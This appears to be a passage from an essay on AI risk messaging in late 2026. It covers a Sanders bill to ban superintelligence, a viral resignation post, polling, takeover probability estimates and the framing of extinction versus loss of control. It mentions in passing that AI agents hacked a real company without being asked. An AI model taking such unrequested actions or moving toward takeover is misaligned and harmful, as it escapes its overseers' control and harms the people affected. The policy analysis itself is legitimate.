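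Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. The bill covers both extinction and loss of human control, since its definition of superintelligence includes any system capable of planning and carrying out the "destruction or disempowerment of humanity" (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

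When Sanders explained the bill, he put loss of control first, asking whether people wanted a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". One supporter, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, instead said the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe".

According to Franzen, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson dismissed the concern that AI was developing beyond human control. The bill had little chance of passing because Republicans controlled Congress.

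Public opinion seemed to change more quickly. Franzen cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which 64% of about 2,300 respondents thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually. One journalist called it a year's worth of changing attitudes in a week. But Blue Rose is close to the Democratic Party, and a think tank has accused it of asking leading questions about AI. The results are dated 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, so it isn't clear how many respondents had heard of him.

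### October to December 2026

The New York City Council invited Coxon and representatives of the big AI companies to a hearing on 5 October as it considered a package of AI safety bills.

In November, Christiano himself began to stress death. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto that an AI-related accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. This is less extreme than it sounds. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so AI would be the most likely cause of an average person's death if it had more than a one-in-five chance of killing them.

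Christiano also said that if AI companies built as fast as they could and nobody intervened, the chance of a takeover would be about 50%. This is consistent with his 15% estimate from September, which allowed for people slowing AI down. For example, if he thought there was a 30% chance of such a race within three years, and no danger otherwise, his overall estimate would be 15%.

Hinton, who had organised the lectures, called it terrifying that a takeover could come within 18 months and said he would pass the warning on to a group of government leaders. The warning was about takeover, though his own best-known estimates are for extinction.

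On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Such limits are mainly a way to keep humans in control. Competition continued, and Amazon released a large new model the next day.

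Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December. In a post quoted in *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), he wrote that AI's creators see a significant chance of it "eliminating our species", and then that "human beings must retain control of this planet". He cited extinction as the reason for alarm and human control as his goal. His bill still hadn't left committee, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he planned to revive it in January.

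### Why these cases can't settle which wording works

The events of September 2026 could be read as a sign that people respond to warnings about death and ignore warnings about loss of control. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay urging "extreme caution" and saying that more intervention might be needed so that "humans remain in control of the future". Pachocki was far more senior, yet Coxon's post set off the panic.

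But Coxon had also quit his job, accused two famous companies by name, and written something people could read in a minute, while Pachocki kept his job and wrote an essay. People still working at Anthropic then confirmed much of what Coxon had said. Nolan points out that this hadn't happened after earlier resignations. If Coxon had written that AI could take power from humans forever, and Hubinger had replied that he put the chance above 10%, the post might have spread just as far.

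Hubinger's post also mentioned everyone dying, gave a number and came from someone more senior, but it got only a little over 10 million views by the BBC's count. Since two posts with nearly the same message can differ about elevenfold in reach, a difference in reach between warnings with different messages could easily have nothing to do with the message.

Earlier warnings of extinction had drawn much less attention. Hinton had been talking about extinction for years, and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement about it in 2023. By September 2026, however, AI agents had hacked a real company without anyone asking them to, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were saying that AI might soon improve itself. Talk of extinction wasn't enough by itself to cause such a panic, though it may have helped once people had other reasons to worry.

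An earlier resignation doesn't help much either. In February 2026, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, saying that the "world is in peril", according to Financial Express' *I resigned from Anthropic* (2026). His wording was vaguer than Coxon's, but he was also leaving to write and study poetry, and he resigned five months before the attack on Hugging Face.

Famous warnings are also a biased sample of all warnings. Suppose each warning has a 1% chance of going viral, regardless of its content, and people issue 100 warnings about death and 20 about loss of control. The chance that at least one goes viral is then 63% for warnings about death and 18% for warnings about control. The famous warnings would mostly be about death, even though both kinds were equally likely to go viral. To correct for this, researchers would have to count the warnings that got little attention too.
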